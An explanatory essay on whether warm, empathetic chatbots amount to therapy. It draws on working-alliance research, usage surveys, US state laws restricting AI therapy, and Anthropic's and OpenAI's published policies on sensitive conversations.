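# Can a conversational AI avoid being therapeutic? The working alliance and the rules against AI therapy

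## The argument and the terms it uses

Psychotherapy is the practice of treating a person's mental health, mostly by talking. Researchers have found for decades that clients tend to do better when they trust their therapist and agree with the therapist about what they are trying to do. They call that relationship the working alliance, and it predicts results across very different treatments. If a good part of what helps in therapy is an attentive, caring exchange, then a conversational AI that is good at such exchanges might help in the same way, even where a law or its own developer forbids it to act as a therapist.

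OpenAI's public statements about ChatGPT show how close a conversational AI can come to therapy. *Helping people when they need it most* lists "Recognize and respond with empathy" among the safeguards for conversations with people who seem vulnerable. *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes the chatbot as a possible "supportive space" for working through feelings that should also guide people to friends, family or a professional when appropriate. According to *Optimizing ChatGPT*, a user who asks whether to break up with a boyfriend should get questions and help weighing the pros and cons, not a verdict. Fox News reported, in its own words rather than OpenAI's, that ChatGPT would do this "without pretending to be a therapist". Yet many people imagine a therapist as roughly this kind of listener, who responds with empathy, withholds verdicts and asks questions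 until the speaker works out an answer.

ChatGPT is a general-purpose chatbot, which means it helps with many tasks and isn't sold as mental health care. Therapy chatbots such as Woebot and Therabot are meant to support mental health, and companion chatbots are meant to offer a continuing personal relationship. The question is hardest for general-purpose chatbots, because people often start using them for some other reason. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 US adults who used chatbots at least weekly for their mental or emotional health. The study also invited users of therapy chatbots, but all 18 participants used general-purpose ones. Most had started with work, school or planning and gradually moved on to personal matters, and one said they didn't remember how they got started.

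### How many people do this

Survey estimates of how many people use chatbots for emotional support or help with mental health range from about 3% to over 60%, and much of the difference comes from who was asked and what they were asked. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, conducted in February 2026. One in ten said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice, as did one in five adults under 30. Only about half of the adults used chatbots at all, so one in ten adults is roughly a fifth of chatbot users. A more recent report, *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026), puts the share at nearly a third of adults who use generative AI, and at almost half of users in severe psychological distress. That study also counted coping advice and other help with mental health, which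 probably explains some of the difference.

More young Americans are asking chatbots for mental health advice. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, found that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21, or about 8.2 million people, had done so by November 2025. A similar survey a year earlier had found 13.1%, according to The Washington Times (2026). Of those in the 2026 study who had sought advice, 91.7% called it somewhat or very helpful, and 63.3% had told nobody they were seeking it.

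Sandle (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support*, reports a very different figure for adolescents in England, nearly 3%. Age may explain part of the gap, since the odds of use in the American survey were more than three times as high at 18 to 21 as at 12 to 14, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

The highest figures call for the most caution. Ueda and colleagues (2026), in *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, found that 35% of 1,805 US adults aged 18 to 49 used AI for mental health support at least once in a typical week. They recruited from a commercial panel with an invitation that mentioned mental health help-seeking, and 70% of respondents had seen a mental health professional at some point. The researchers warn against reading their percentages as national estimates. A survey of 19,000 adults in 18 countries by the insurer AXA and the polling firm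 Ipsos found that more than six in ten people seek mental health advice through AI (Euronews, 2026). That figure is so far above the others that it is a poor guide to the typical adult. Even by Pew's figure, though, tens of millions of Americans use AI this way.

### The working alliance

The standard account of the alliance comes from the psychologist Edward Bordin. In *The Generalizability of the Psychoanalytic Concept of the Working Alliance* (1979), he adapted a psychoanalytic idea to fit any kind of therapy. In his account, the alliance consists of agreement on goals, agreement on tasks, and a bond.

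A person who gives way to everybody and is miserable about it might agree with a behaviour therapist on the *goal* of standing up for themselves more often. The *task* might be to keep a daily record of their submissive and assertive acts and the circumstances of each (the record-keeping is Bordin's own example). The *bond* is the trust the person needs to share an honest record. Bordin noted that this bond differs in kind, though not necessarily in strength, from the one that develops when a therapist shares their own feelings with a patient. Therapy that explores the more protected parts of a person's inner life needs more trust than therapy that involves filling in forms.

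The three components depend on each other. Bordin thought that a task would help only to the extent that the therapist could connect it vividly with the patient's own sense of what was wrong, and Horvath and Marx likewise require that both parties see the tasks as relevant and effective. But Bordin made an exception for client-centred therapy, where the therapist mostly listens with empathy and leaves the direction to the client. There, the therapist and client may never state the tasks, which emerge gradually from the conversation. So the lack of an explicit plan does not by itself rule out an alliance with a chatbot.

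A therapist and patient can have an alliance without always agreeing. *From Alliance to Nexus* describes moments, which therapists call ruptures, when a therapist has to challenge a patient and the relationship suffers for a while. The paper treats empathy as a feature of the relationship in addition to Bordin's three, so the alliance and empathy appear as separate terms in the argument below.

Bordin thought the alliance could also form outside psychotherapy. In his 1979 paper, he defines it as existing between a person who seeks change and one who offers to help bring it about, and extends it to students and teachers, to community groups and their leaders and, with a little stretching, to children and parents. In a footnote, he suggests that even prison staff and inmates typically reach an alliance of sorts, whose aim is to get through their time together with as little upset as possible.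 Bordin always had two people in mind, and had no reason to ask whether software can be a party to an agreement.

Researchers usually measure the alliance with a questionnaire, the Working Alliance Inventory. *CARE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a short version with 12 statements, four for each component, which the client rates from "seldom" to "always". In a second version, the therapist rates the same things. Each score therefore reflects either the client's or the therapist's view of the relationship.

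### Common factors and specific techniques

The alliance is the best known of the *common factors*, the ingredients that most therapies share. *The Role of Common Factors in Psychotherapy Outcomes* (Cuijpers, Reijnders and Huibers, 2019) also lists the patient's expectations and a rationale that helps the patient understand why the problems arose and what can be done about them. *Specific techniques* are the procedures that belong to a particular therapy. For example, cognitive therapists work on changing unhelpful thoughts, and therapists using exposure for a phobia have the patient face the feared situation step by step.

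The border between the two is less clear than the definitions suggest. Cuijpers and colleagues reproduce a long list of common factors from the research literature, grouped under support, learning and action. Support includes reassurance, release of tension and the therapist's warmth. But the list also includes advice, feedback, practice and "encouragement to face fears", which is hard to distinguish from an informal version of exposure. A chatbot that offers "only" common factors could therefore be offering much more than kindness.

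### Reading the numbers

A *correlation*, written r, measures how closely two things vary together. It runs from −1 through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (a perfect one). Squaring it gives the *share of variance explained*, which is how much of the spread in one measure can be predicted from the other, whether or not one causes the other. In Li and colleagues' study of more than 700 online counselling sessions in China, both client and counsellor filled in the alliance questionnaire after the session. Their ratings of the bond correlated at only 0.22. Squared, that is about 0.05, so the counsellors' ratings predicted about 5% of the variation in the clients' ratings.

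A *standardised difference*, written d or g, is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals differ. The g version adds a correction for small samples. If scores on a depression scale have a standard deviation of 10 points and the treated group averages 5 points better than the untreated one, d is 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

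With groups of equal size, a correlation r converts to d by the formula d = 2r/√(1 − r²). *Improving treatment outcomes for adolescents with borderline personality disorder* gives the correlation between alliance and outcome, 0.28, as equivalent to a d of 0.58. The arithmetic is correct, but the result can mislead because readers are used to seeing d as the effect of a treatment, and here it still describes a correlation.

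To find out whether a treatment causes improvement, researchers prefer a *randomised trial*, which assigns people to groups by chance so that the groups differ at the start only by luck. The result depends heavily on what the comparison group gets. A *waiting-list control* group gets nothing until the study is over, while an *active control* group gets something else that takes similar time and attention, such as supportive conversation without the technique under study.

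A treatment may beat a waiting list because of its techniques, the attention patients receive, the hope that comes with being treated, or some mixture of these. An active control rules out some of these explanations. *Blocking the Reflection* mentions the waiting-list comparison as a ground for criticising the trial of Therabot, in which the chatbot's users improved on measures of depression and anxiety. Cuijpers and colleagues stress that even a very good trial can show that a therapy works without showing how.

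### The argument

A *warm reflective AI* is a conversational AI that acknowledges feelings, restates what the user said and responds with apparent care. A *rule against simulated therapy* is any law, company policy or model instruction that prohibits an AI from providing or imitating psychotherapy. The argument has four steps.

1. The alliance and empathy produce much of therapy's benefit.
2. A warm reflective AI supplies the alliance and empathy.
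3. So a warm reflective AI has therapeutic effects, whatever anyone calls it.
4. So a rule that permits warmth and forbids simulated therapy permits and forbids the same thing.

Step 1 is a respectable position in psychotherapy research. *The specificity of psychotherapeutic competence* summarises the case for it: the average effect of therapy is large, the differences between kinds of therapy are small, and the quality of the alliance predicts success in all of them. *The algorithmic patient* goes further, saying that on many accounts the relationship is "the intervention itself". But the word "produce" in step 1 makes a causal claim, and most of the evidence is about prediction. Clients who are already getting better may like their therapists more, so a test of step 1 has to show whether the alliance causes improvement or only accompanies it.

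Step 2 depends on whether people form an alliance with a chatbot in Bordin's full sense of goals, tasks and a bond, or only something that scores like one on a questionnaire. Step 3 adds two empirical claims. The first is that users of such systems improve more than they would have without them. The second, implied by the words "whatever anyone calls it", is that the effect doesn't depend on how the system is labelled. But if the effect depends partly on users believing that they are in treatment, or that somebody on the other side cares, then a disclaimer saying that the system is an AI and not a therapist might weaken it.

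Step 4 changes the subject from an effect to a practice, therapy. In step 3, a *therapeutic effect* is an improvement in symptoms or wellbeing, whatever produced it. *Alliance*, a theoretical paper on the subject, gives a basic definition of therapy as a learning process in which a therapist uses psychological techniques, in scheduled meetings with a patient, with the goal of relieving the patient's disorders. An improvement doesn't show that any of this took place. For example, if a man tells his barber about his divorce and then sleeps well for the first time in weeks, the conversation had a therapeutic effect, but the barber did not practise psychotherapy.

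To get from step 3 to step 4, the argument needs an unstated premise, roughly that *a rule against simulated therapy forbids anything that produces therapeutic effects by the means that therapy uses*. The conclusion follows if this premise is added, but otherwise a legislator can accept the first three steps and still forbid the practice without forbidding the effect.

Whether the premise is true depends partly on what the existing rules say and partly on what therapy is. People who think the relationship is the treatment have reason to accept the premise, while those who see therapy as a set of techniques, or as a professional role with duties attached, do not. Vecchione and colleagues see it as a professional role. They grant that the alliance is among the most robust predictors of improvement, but deny that an alliance-like exchange with a chatbot is equivalent to therapy, because therapeutic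 care also requires clinical judgment, institutional accountability and the capacity to challenge the patterns that keep a person unwell. *The algorithmic patient* uses the term "Turing trap" for the temptation to judge whether an AI provides therapy by its ability to match the outputs of human therapy, such as fewer symptoms and satisfied users.

Developers can also test step 4 in practice by trying to remove the therapy-like parts of a chatbot while keeping it warm. If they succeed, warmth and simulated therapy are separate things, and a rule can permit one and forbid the other. The four steps don't cover harm, but rule-makers have to consider it. Warm conversation may lead some users to rely on a chatbot for comfort in a way that displaces other support or interferes with daily life. If it does, rule-makers need to pay attention to warm conversation as well, even though the rule permits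 it.

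## What existing rules forbid

Whether a rule against simulated therapy also forbids warmth depends on its wording, and legislators have worded these rules in very different ways. Suppose a woman whose marriage has just ended writes to a general-purpose chatbot at two in the morning. It replies that this sounds exhausting, restates what she said about the empty house, and asks how she has been sleeping. A legislature that wants to keep AI out of therapy could regulate four things about this exchange:

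- It could regulate a *claim*. The company then breaks the rule if its advertising, or the chatbot, presents the chatbot as a therapist.
- It could regulate a *purpose or setting*. The company breaks the rule if it offers the conversation as treatment, or if the conversation happens in a clinic.
- It could regulate a *design*. The company breaks the rule if it built the chatbot to do a therapist's work.
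- It could regulate a *behaviour*. The company breaks the rule if the chatbot reflects her feelings or reassures her, whatever anyone calls this and whatever it is for.

Only a rule about behaviour would forbid the reply itself. The argument depends on the unstated premise that a rule against simulated therapy also forbids whatever helps people by the same means. That is true of a rule that forbids every chatbot to reassure people, but not of one that forbids companies to call their chatbots therapists, as many American rules do. Some statutes list empathy and reassurance, but those lists limit how therapists may use AI in their own practice.

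### Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which took effect on August 1, 2025, defines "therapeutic communication" and gives five examples: interacting with clients to understand or reflect their thoughts and emotions, providing guidance or therapeutic strategies, offering "emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" to someone in distress, working with clients on therapeutic goals or treatment plans, and giving feedback on behaviour. The examples include empathy, and some resemble the goals and tasks in Bordin's account of the working alliance. The reply to the woman at two in the morning would match at least two of them.

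But the definition covers an interaction only if it takes place "in a clinical or professional setting" and somebody intends it to "diagnose, treat, or address" a mental, emotional or behavioural health concern. "Address" is a broad word, and asking a distressed person how she is sleeping arguably addresses an emotional concern. The condition about the setting excludes much more, including conversations she has with an AI at home.

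The Act uses the term to limit licensed professionals, who may not let AI interact directly with clients in any therapeutic communication. They also may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, produce treatment plans that they haven't reviewed and approved, or detect emotions or mental states. These are limits on what a therapist may allow, although Lopopolo (2026), in *U.S. states are all over the map on how to regulate AI*, presents them as things the Act forbids an AI system to do, which makes them sound like limits on every chatbot. An Illinois therapist who set up a chatbot to comfort clients between sessions would therefore break the law, but the same clients could open ChatGPT on their own and get much the same comfort. The distinction is coherent, even if it looks odd, because the state licenses therapists and can hold them to a higher standard, and a client has good reason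 to think that a chatbot supplied by their therapist is part of the treatment.

Under a separate ban, no individual, corporation or other entity may "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer" therapy or psychotherapy services to the public, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts them. The state can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and the circumstances. For this ban, the Illinois General Assembly defined therapy services as those "provided to diagnose, treat, or improve an individual's mental health or behavioral health", a different definition that mentions neither empathy nor setting.

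Whether the definition covers general-purpose chatbots depends on how one reads "provided to" and "improve". If it covers every service that people use to feel better, it includes gyms and meditation classes. If "provided to" refers to the purpose for which a company offers its service, a general-purpose chatbot probably falls outside the definition, because its maker offers it for writing, programming, planning and many other tasks. The narrower reading seems more natural, given how much the broader one would forbid. But even under the narrower reading, a company that trains its chatbot to respond to distress, and publicly describes it as a possible "supportive space", as OpenAI does, has given a regulator some evidence of purpose.

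The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material. A chatbot can't use the first two exemptions, because religious counselling has to come from clergy or other religious leaders, and peer support from individuals with lived experience of mental health conditions or of recovery from substance use. The third covers publicly available self-help and educational material that does "not purport to offer therapy or psychotherapy services". A paperback about divorce clearly qualifies. It is less clear that a program counts as "material" when it writes a new answer for each reader. If it does, a company can keep the exemption by not claiming to offer therapy, and for such products the Illinois ban mostly restricts what companies claim. Lopopolo reads the Act roughly this way, and reports that it does not restrict self-help apps "sold as nothing more than self-help".

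The woman's conversation is therefore probably legal in Illinois. A company would find it much harder to defend a chatbot that screened her for depression, drew up a ten-week plan and checked her progress against it. The Act forbids providing therapy as well as advertising it, so a disclaimer on every message wouldn't by itself make that chatbot legal. Cases between these two are doubtful, such as a general-purpose chatbot taking her through a cognitive therapy exercise because she directly asked for one.

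### Claims and design in other states

Nevada acted two months before Illinois. The California State Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses therapists, summarizes the Nevada law, AB 406, in its *Bill Analysis* (2026). An AI provider may not claim, or program its system to claim, that the system is a therapist or can provide professional mental or behavioural health care. The law also prohibits anyone from programming an AI system to provide services within a mental health professional's scope of practice. This second prohibition regulates design, so it applies even to a company that makes no claims about its system.

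A rule about design suits older software better than it suits language models. When a programmer wrote every reply of a chatbot by hand, an inspector could read the script and see what it was for. But a language model can hold a therapy-like conversation largely because it can hold conversations in general, and a user can ask it to act as a cognitive therapist in one sentence. Whether the company or the user programmed that behavior may depend on what the company did beyond general training. Teaching a model to respond kindly to distress is quite different from building it to treat depression, though there is no sharp line between them.

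Lopopolo puts Nevada's penalty at up to $15,000 per violation and says the law also covers schools. School staff may use AI for scheduling or to tidy up notes, but may not give it a student's words and ask whether the student is in crisis. As in Illinois, the detailed limits on behaviour apply to people in professional roles.

Vermont's law of June 2026 resembles the Illinois ban. According to DHInsights, it forbids corporations and other entities from offering mental health services to the public, including through AI, unless a mental health professional provides them or they are part of approved research. The Illinois ban has no exception for research. Vermont's is useful because researchers can't find out whether a therapy chatbot helps without letting people use one.

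Other states have regulated only what companies and chatbots claim. Tennessee bars chatbots from posing as licensed professionals, according to Lopopolo. California has had a similar rule, AB 489, since January 1, 2026, which covers health professions in general. According to the California State Board of Behavioral Sciences, it forbids any term, letter or phrase implying that a licensed human is giving the care or advice. The rule applies to a system's advertising and functionality, and each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation. Neither state's rule limits how warm the chatbot in the example can be, provided it doesn't claim to be a psychologist. A state may not need a new law for this, since Pennsylvania sued Character.AI under existing medical licensing rules after one of the company's chatbots posed as a psychiatrist.

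Utah instead permits AI therapy under certain conditions. Its law, HB 452, covers chatbots built for the kind of private conversation a person might have with a licensed counsellor, where a reasonable user would believe the chatbot was offering therapy. According to Lopopolo, such a chatbot must identify itself as AI, and its supplier may not sell users' health details or target advertisements based on what users type. The law does not cover scripted tools, such as guided-meditation apps. A supplier that writes a thorough safety policy and files it with the state is protected against any claim that it practised therapy without a licence.

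Utah's legislators evidently thought that a chatbot could come close enough to practising therapy for its supplier to want this shield, and they preferred to regulate it openly. Their definition also depends partly on what a reasonable user would believe, while the Illinois ban depends on the service's purpose. If warmth leads people to think that they are in therapy, it could help to bring a chatbot under Utah's law. The supplier would then have to make disclosures and protect data, but the chatbot could remain warm.

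New York does regulate behaviour, but through a requirement instead of a ban. Companies whose chatbots act as friends or romantic partners must have them detect signs of self-harm and direct the user to a crisis service. Illinois, by contrast, forbids therapists to let AI detect mental states at all. The two rules bind different people, so no one has to obey both. New York's rule responds to the worry that a machine will miss a crisis, and Illinois's to the worry that a machine will take over a clinician's judgment.

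### Colorado

The Colorado General Assembly considered a broad ban and then dropped it. The bill as introduced would have barred anyone from offering psychotherapy to the public, including through AI, unless someone the state permits to practise provided it. The later *House Floor Amendment* (2026) kept this ban and added that an AI system must not provide or guide psychotherapy, counselling or diagnosis, or attempt to, unless a professional took part live. The governor approved *House Bill 26-1195* on June 3, 2026, without either clause.

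Colorado's enacted law sets different rules for therapists and everyone else. For therapists, it copies the Illinois list of therapeutic communication, including empathy and reassurance, almost word for word. Therapists may not let AI interact with clients in any of these ways unless the therapist, client and AI are all taking part in real time. The law omits the Illinois ban on detecting emotions, although the Colorado bill included it when introduced.

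For everyone else, the law restricts what they may say about an AI system. Nobody may use a term, letter or phrase that implies that the system's output comes from a licensed therapist, is endorsed by one or is equivalent to a therapist's services, or represent that the system provides psychotherapy. It is also unlawful to suggest that a user's data has protection comparable to therapist-client confidentiality, if a reasonable user would believe it.

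These limits apply to advertising, the interface and the system's *outputs*. If the chatbot told the woman at two in the morning to think of it as her therapist, or promised that everything she wrote was as private as a therapy session, the company could be in breach even though no employee wrote those sentences. To comply, the company therefore has to control how its model describes itself and its confidentiality in conversation, but the model may still comfort her.

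The Colorado General Assembly also exempted a long list of tools, so long as they don't diagnose or treat mental health disorders and clearly disclose that they are no substitute for clinical care. The list includes journaling, mood monitoring, breathing exercises, goal setting, "therapeutic homework" and "safety planning", which usually means working out in advance what to do in a suicidal crisis. Therapists use many of these as specific techniques. A company in Colorado can therefore offer both warmth and a fair number of techniques, but it still can't offer them as treatment for a disorder. Puzzlingly, the exemption also covers products that the federal Food and Drug Administration has cleared for delivering behavioural health interventions, but only if they don't treat mental health disorders. Few products seem likely to meet both conditions.

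Existing Colorado law defines psychotherapy more narrowly than Illinois law does. According to the Colorado General Assembly's summary of the original bill, psychotherapy is treatment, assessment or counselling "in a professional relationship", for purposes that include relieving disorders and resolving emotional or relationship conflicts. It follows "a planned procedure of intervention", usually over a period of time, and the legislature wants courts and regulators to read the definition "in its narrowest sense". The woman may well resolve an emotional conflict with the chatbot's help, but she has no professional relationship with it and their conversation follows no planned procedure. The definition would also exclude the barber in the previous section, for the same reasons.

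### Why the counts of states differ

Lopopolo's article, updated on July 30, 2026, counts "at least six" states that have acted against AI chatbots offering something close to mental health care: Illinois, Nevada, Utah, New York, Texas and Pennsylvania. On November 10, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) listed Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. Only Illinois and Nevada are on both lists.

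New legislation is a poor explanation for the difference between the two journalists' counts, because Colorado and Vermont had both passed their laws before Lopopolo's article was last updated. Ruder counted only bans, while Lopopolo included any state that had taken action, even Utah, which permits these chatbots, and Texas and Pennsylvania, which relied on older statutes.

People also disagree about what counts as a ban. Colorado's law, as enacted, has no general prohibition on offering AI psychotherapy, and its new limits on chatbot companies concern what they and their systems claim. The state's ordinary licensing law might still apply to a company that practised psychotherapy, but only within the narrow definition above. Yet Colorado House Democrats say that their law makes sure psychotherapy is "human-delivered by a licensed professional", and anyone who relied on that description would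 list it as a ban. Tennessee's rule is about posing as a professional. The number of states on a list is therefore a poor guide to whether a chatbot may comfort people in those states. The verbs in each statute are a much better guide, because a rule against what companies *provide* or *program* can cover a company that makes no claims, unlike a rule against what they *advertise* or *represent*.

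### California's SB 903

California came close to passing its own law in 2026. Senator Steve Padilla's bill, SB 903, began as a near copy of the Illinois Act, with the same title. According to the California State Board of Behavioral Sciences, the April 7 version still barred any individual or company from providing, advertising or offering psychotherapy services, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducted them. It also copied the Illinois list of forms of "psychotherapeutic communication", which includes emotional support and empathy.

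The board supported the bill on condition that it was amended, and pointed to a practical difficulty. California has separate boards for psychologists, physicians, nurses, and (sharing one board) family therapists and clinical social workers. If a chatbot provided a restricted service without saying which profession it was practising, it would be unclear which board should act. A rule about what chatbots claim to be avoids some of this difficulty, since the psychologists' board would handle a chatbot that calls itself a psychologist.

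By the end of the session, legislators had rewritten SB 903's central ban. CalMatters' *SB 903* (2026) reproduces the official digest of each version. The last version would have prohibited "advertising or otherwise purporting to offer psychotherapy services" through companion chatbots. Like Colorado's bill, SB 903 had moved from forbidding a service towards forbidding claims to offer it. But its limits on AI making therapeutic decisions or detecting emotions had become stricter. Earlier digests applied these limits to licensed professionals, while the final digest applied them to any "individual, corporation, or entity", unless a licensed professional reviewed and approved what the AI did. It is unclear from the digest how far the limits would have reached beyond businesses that provide or facilitate psychotherapy.

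*California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, a press release from Senator Steve Padilla's office, said the bill would prohibit AI from providing or advertising therapy. Padilla said AI can be a tool for licensed professionals but "cannot be the professional itself". Most of the products named in the release, such as TherapistGPT and "Abby-Your AI Therapist", advertise therapy in their names. Joy Alafia of the California Association of Marriage and Family Therapists, who supported the bill, warned that the technology may "simply provide validation versus providing true therapeutic guidance". On this view, a chatbot's validation is less than therapy, and the danger is that clients will mistake it for therapy, not that chatbots do therapists' work well without a licence. Someone who believes this can consistently forbid chatbots from being labelled as therapy while allowing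 them to offer validation.

LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) records that the bill passed the Senate by 40 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 74 to 1, though Padilla's office gave the Assembly vote as 71 to 4. Despite those margins, the bill drew opposition from the technology trade group TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce, the California Hospital Association and the California Medical Association, among others, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 30, 2026.

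Earlier the same month, Newsom had signed a different chatbot bill, SB 1119, which adds protections for minors who use companion chatbots and requires independent child safety audits, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). For adults, the veto left California with AB 489's rule about claims and the state's ordinary licensing laws, which forbid anyone to practise family therapy, clinical social work or professional counselling without a licence. Those laws don't mention AI, and the board's question about who would enforce them against a chatbot is still unanswered.

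### What the companies tell their models

Developers have also written rules, which apply more directly to the conversation. Anthropic, which makes the general-purpose chatbot Claude, publishes a protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm. In it, Anthropic says that Claude is "not designed as a therapist" or as a substitute for clinical care, and that it does not intend Claude to provide diagnoses, therapy or treatment recommendations. Anthropic also says it has trained Claude to detect distress and respond "with empathy and care", while referring people to professionals and encouraging them to contact people they trust.

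In terms of the four kinds of rule, Anthropic disclaims a purpose and a design, and requires a behaviour. These positions are compatible, just as a swimming teacher can know how to resuscitate someone without being a paramedic. But the protocol gives a clinical reason for the warmth. According to the protocol, Claude should remain supportive because evidence-based approaches to crisis intervention treat reducing isolation, helping people regulate their emotions and "ensuring individuals feel heard" as critical to stabilising a person in crisis. Anthropic thus expects the warmth to do some good of the kind clinicians aim at. It accepts something like step 3 of the argument, that warmth can have therapeutic effects, but rejects step 4.

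Anthropic also runs automated systems, separate from the model, that look for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm in its consumer app. When they find any, the app displays a banner with crisis lines, where the person can reach trained people. A therapist worried about a client would assess the danger and take some responsibility for what happened next. Under the protocol, Claude instead stays supportive and encourages the person to contact other people. So the company allows Claude to support a person, including with empathy, but not to take charge of their care.

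OpenAI's public statements about ChatGPT combine empathy and referral in a similar way. The company's fullest account of how its models should behave is the *Model Spec* (2025). The October 27, 2025 version ranks instructions by authority. Nobody can override "root" instructions. OpenAI can vary "system" instructions for particular products or users. Below these are defaults that outside developers or users can change, and at the bottom are "guidelines", which the context of a conversation can override without anyone asking.

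This ranking matters because companies build their own products on OpenAI's models. The Model Spec gives these developers "broad latitude", subject to the higher levels and to OpenAI's separate usage policies. If a restriction on acting like a therapist is only a default, a company that wants a more therapist-like chatbot can switch it off, and one that wants a brisk coding assistant can make the model less warm. The rule then describes only how ChatGPT behaves when nobody has asked for anything else. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the document, so a written rule is imperfect evidence of how they will behave.

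The Model Spec's root-level instructions, which developers and users can't override, include avoiding behaviour that could "violate laws", and OpenAI says that it may adapt its models to local laws. If regulators in Illinois decided that comforting a distressed person counts as a service "provided to" improve mental health, a model that followed the Model Spec would have to become colder with users there. If they settled on the narrower reading, the model could go on comforting people in Illinois, as long as it didn't offer them treatment.

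## The view that the relationship is the treatment

A company can train a model to comfort people without treating them only if comfort and treatment are different, and many psychotherapists doubt that they are. They think people get better in therapy mainly because of how another person listens and responds to them, which also happens, less reliably, between friends. In *Generative artificial intelligence in psychotherapy* (2026), a survey of mental health professionals in several countries, the most prominent theme in the written answers was that the relationship is the irreducible core of therapy.

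Those professionals concluded that AI can't replace a therapist. But someone who shares their premise and thinks a chatbot can supply something close enough to the relationship will reach nearly the opposite conclusion.

### Rogers's six conditions

The psychologist Carl Rogers stated the view most boldly. In *The Necessary and Sufficient Conditions of Therapeutic Personality Change* (1957), he proposed that six conditions, if they last for some time, are enough to bring about change:

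1. Two people are in psychological contact, so that each makes some difference to the other's experience.
2. One of them, the client, is anxious or vulnerable, because their picture of themselves doesn't fit what they are going through.
3. The therapist is genuine in the relationship and doesn't put up a front.
4. The therapist accepts the client warmly and without conditions.
5. The therapist understands the client's experience from the inside, and tries to convey this.
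6. The client perceives the acceptance and the understanding, at least to a small degree.

For Rogers, empathy meant understanding the client from the inside. Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2023) quote his definition in *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective*. He described empathy as sensing what the client is going through "as if it were your own", while never forgetting that it isn't.

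The list contains no diagnosis, technique or professional training. Rogers thought that techniques helped only by conveying acceptance and understanding. He also didn't think that therapy differed in kind from the other relationships in people's lives. He wrote that good friendships meet all six conditions for brief moments, and that a therapist makes those moments last. By this standard, the barber who listened to a man talk about his divorce may have done for a few minutes what a therapist does.

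### Frank on what healers share

The psychiatrist Jerome Frank came to a similar view by comparing therapies with one another and with religious healing. He first made the case in *Persuasion and Healing* (1961). *On Persuasion and Healing*, a later reflection on the book, recounts that he attributed much of the effectiveness of psychotherapies to four features they all share.

Frank (1975), in *General Psychotherapy*, argues that people who come to therapy share a condition he calls demoralisation, whatever their diagnosis. They can't cope with a problem that they and the people around them expect them to handle, so they lose confidence, feel alone and stop looking ahead. Frank cites a comparison by Kellner and Sheffield in which 60% of people in psychiatric treatment complained of having no hope, against 6.5% of people who weren't.

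Frank argued that every therapy restores morale in the same way. The patient has a relationship with someone who cares what happens to them and believes they can master the problem, and at first the patient relies on the therapist's hope. They meet in a place that people associate with healing, such as a temple or a consulting room, where the patient can safely express their feelings. The therapist offers an explanation of the trouble that people in that culture find convincing, whether it comes from demonology, witchcraft or science. Frank reports that at one conference of rival schools, the speakers introduced their methods with anatomical charts, polygraph tracings and animal experiments. Finally, the patient and therapist take part in a procedure that they both believe in. Frank suspected that the content of the explanation and the procedure hardly mattered, so long as they raised the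 patient's morale.

In Frank's account, friends and therapists both relieve demoralisation, but at different levels of severity. Advice or reassurance from family or friends is enough for mild cases, and most patients see a therapist only after other people have failed to help them.

### Wampold's contextual model

The psychologist Bruce Wampold has developed these ideas into what he calls the *contextual model*. As Wampold (2015) explains in *How important are the common factors in psychotherapy?*, therapist and patient must first form an initial bond. People judge whether a face is trustworthy within a tenth of a second, and Wampold supposes that patients also take in the therapist's clothes and the diplomas on the wall. They bring expectations from their culture, their friends and any earlier treatment. More patients drop out after the first session than at any other point, so a good deal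 seems to depend on this stage. Once the bond exists, therapy can help by three routes:

- *The real relationship.* The patient has a human connection with an empathic, caring person. It is confidential, within legal limits, and it survives the admission of an affair or of something shameful. Wampold expects it to help most when the patient's other relationships are few or chaotic.
- *Expectations.* Patients usually arrive with an explanation of their distress that offers no way out. The therapist supplies one that does, and the patient comes to believe that the tasks of therapy will help.
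- *Healthy actions.* The therapist gets the patient to do something that is good for them, such as repairing a friendship, questioning a harsh belief or expressing a feeling they have avoided.

In Wampold's model, empathy helps mainly through the real relationship. The working alliance matters more for expectations and healthy actions, since patients are unlikely to put faith or effort into tasks they don't accept. Wampold keeps techniques in the model, but he thinks very different techniques can have the same effect if the patient believes in them and acts on them. His opponents think particular techniques correct particular psychological problems, so they expect the therapies with the most powerful techniques to get better results.

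### The evidence

Researchers can test that disagreement by assigning patients to different therapies and comparing the results. In 1997, Wampold and colleagues pooled such comparisons from six journals. The differences clustered around zero, and even under the assumptions most favourable to finding a difference, the true gap was about 0.2 standard deviations. Wampold's 2015 review reports roughly the same ceiling across meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. With a gap of that size, a random patient from the better therapy would do better than a random patient from the other about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

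The choice of therapist seems to matter more. Wampold cites a meta-analysis in which the differences between therapists giving the same treatment were equivalent to a d of 0.35 in clinical trials (29 studies) and 0.55 in ordinary practice (17 studies). According to Wampold, the more effective therapists form stronger alliances with a range of patients.

But therapies could get equal results in different ways, just as two drugs can lower blood pressure by the same amount through different mechanisms. The 1997 analysis also covered only treatments that their providers intended to be therapeutic. Such treatments typically come with an explanation and a plan, so their equal results are little evidence of how well listening would work without either.

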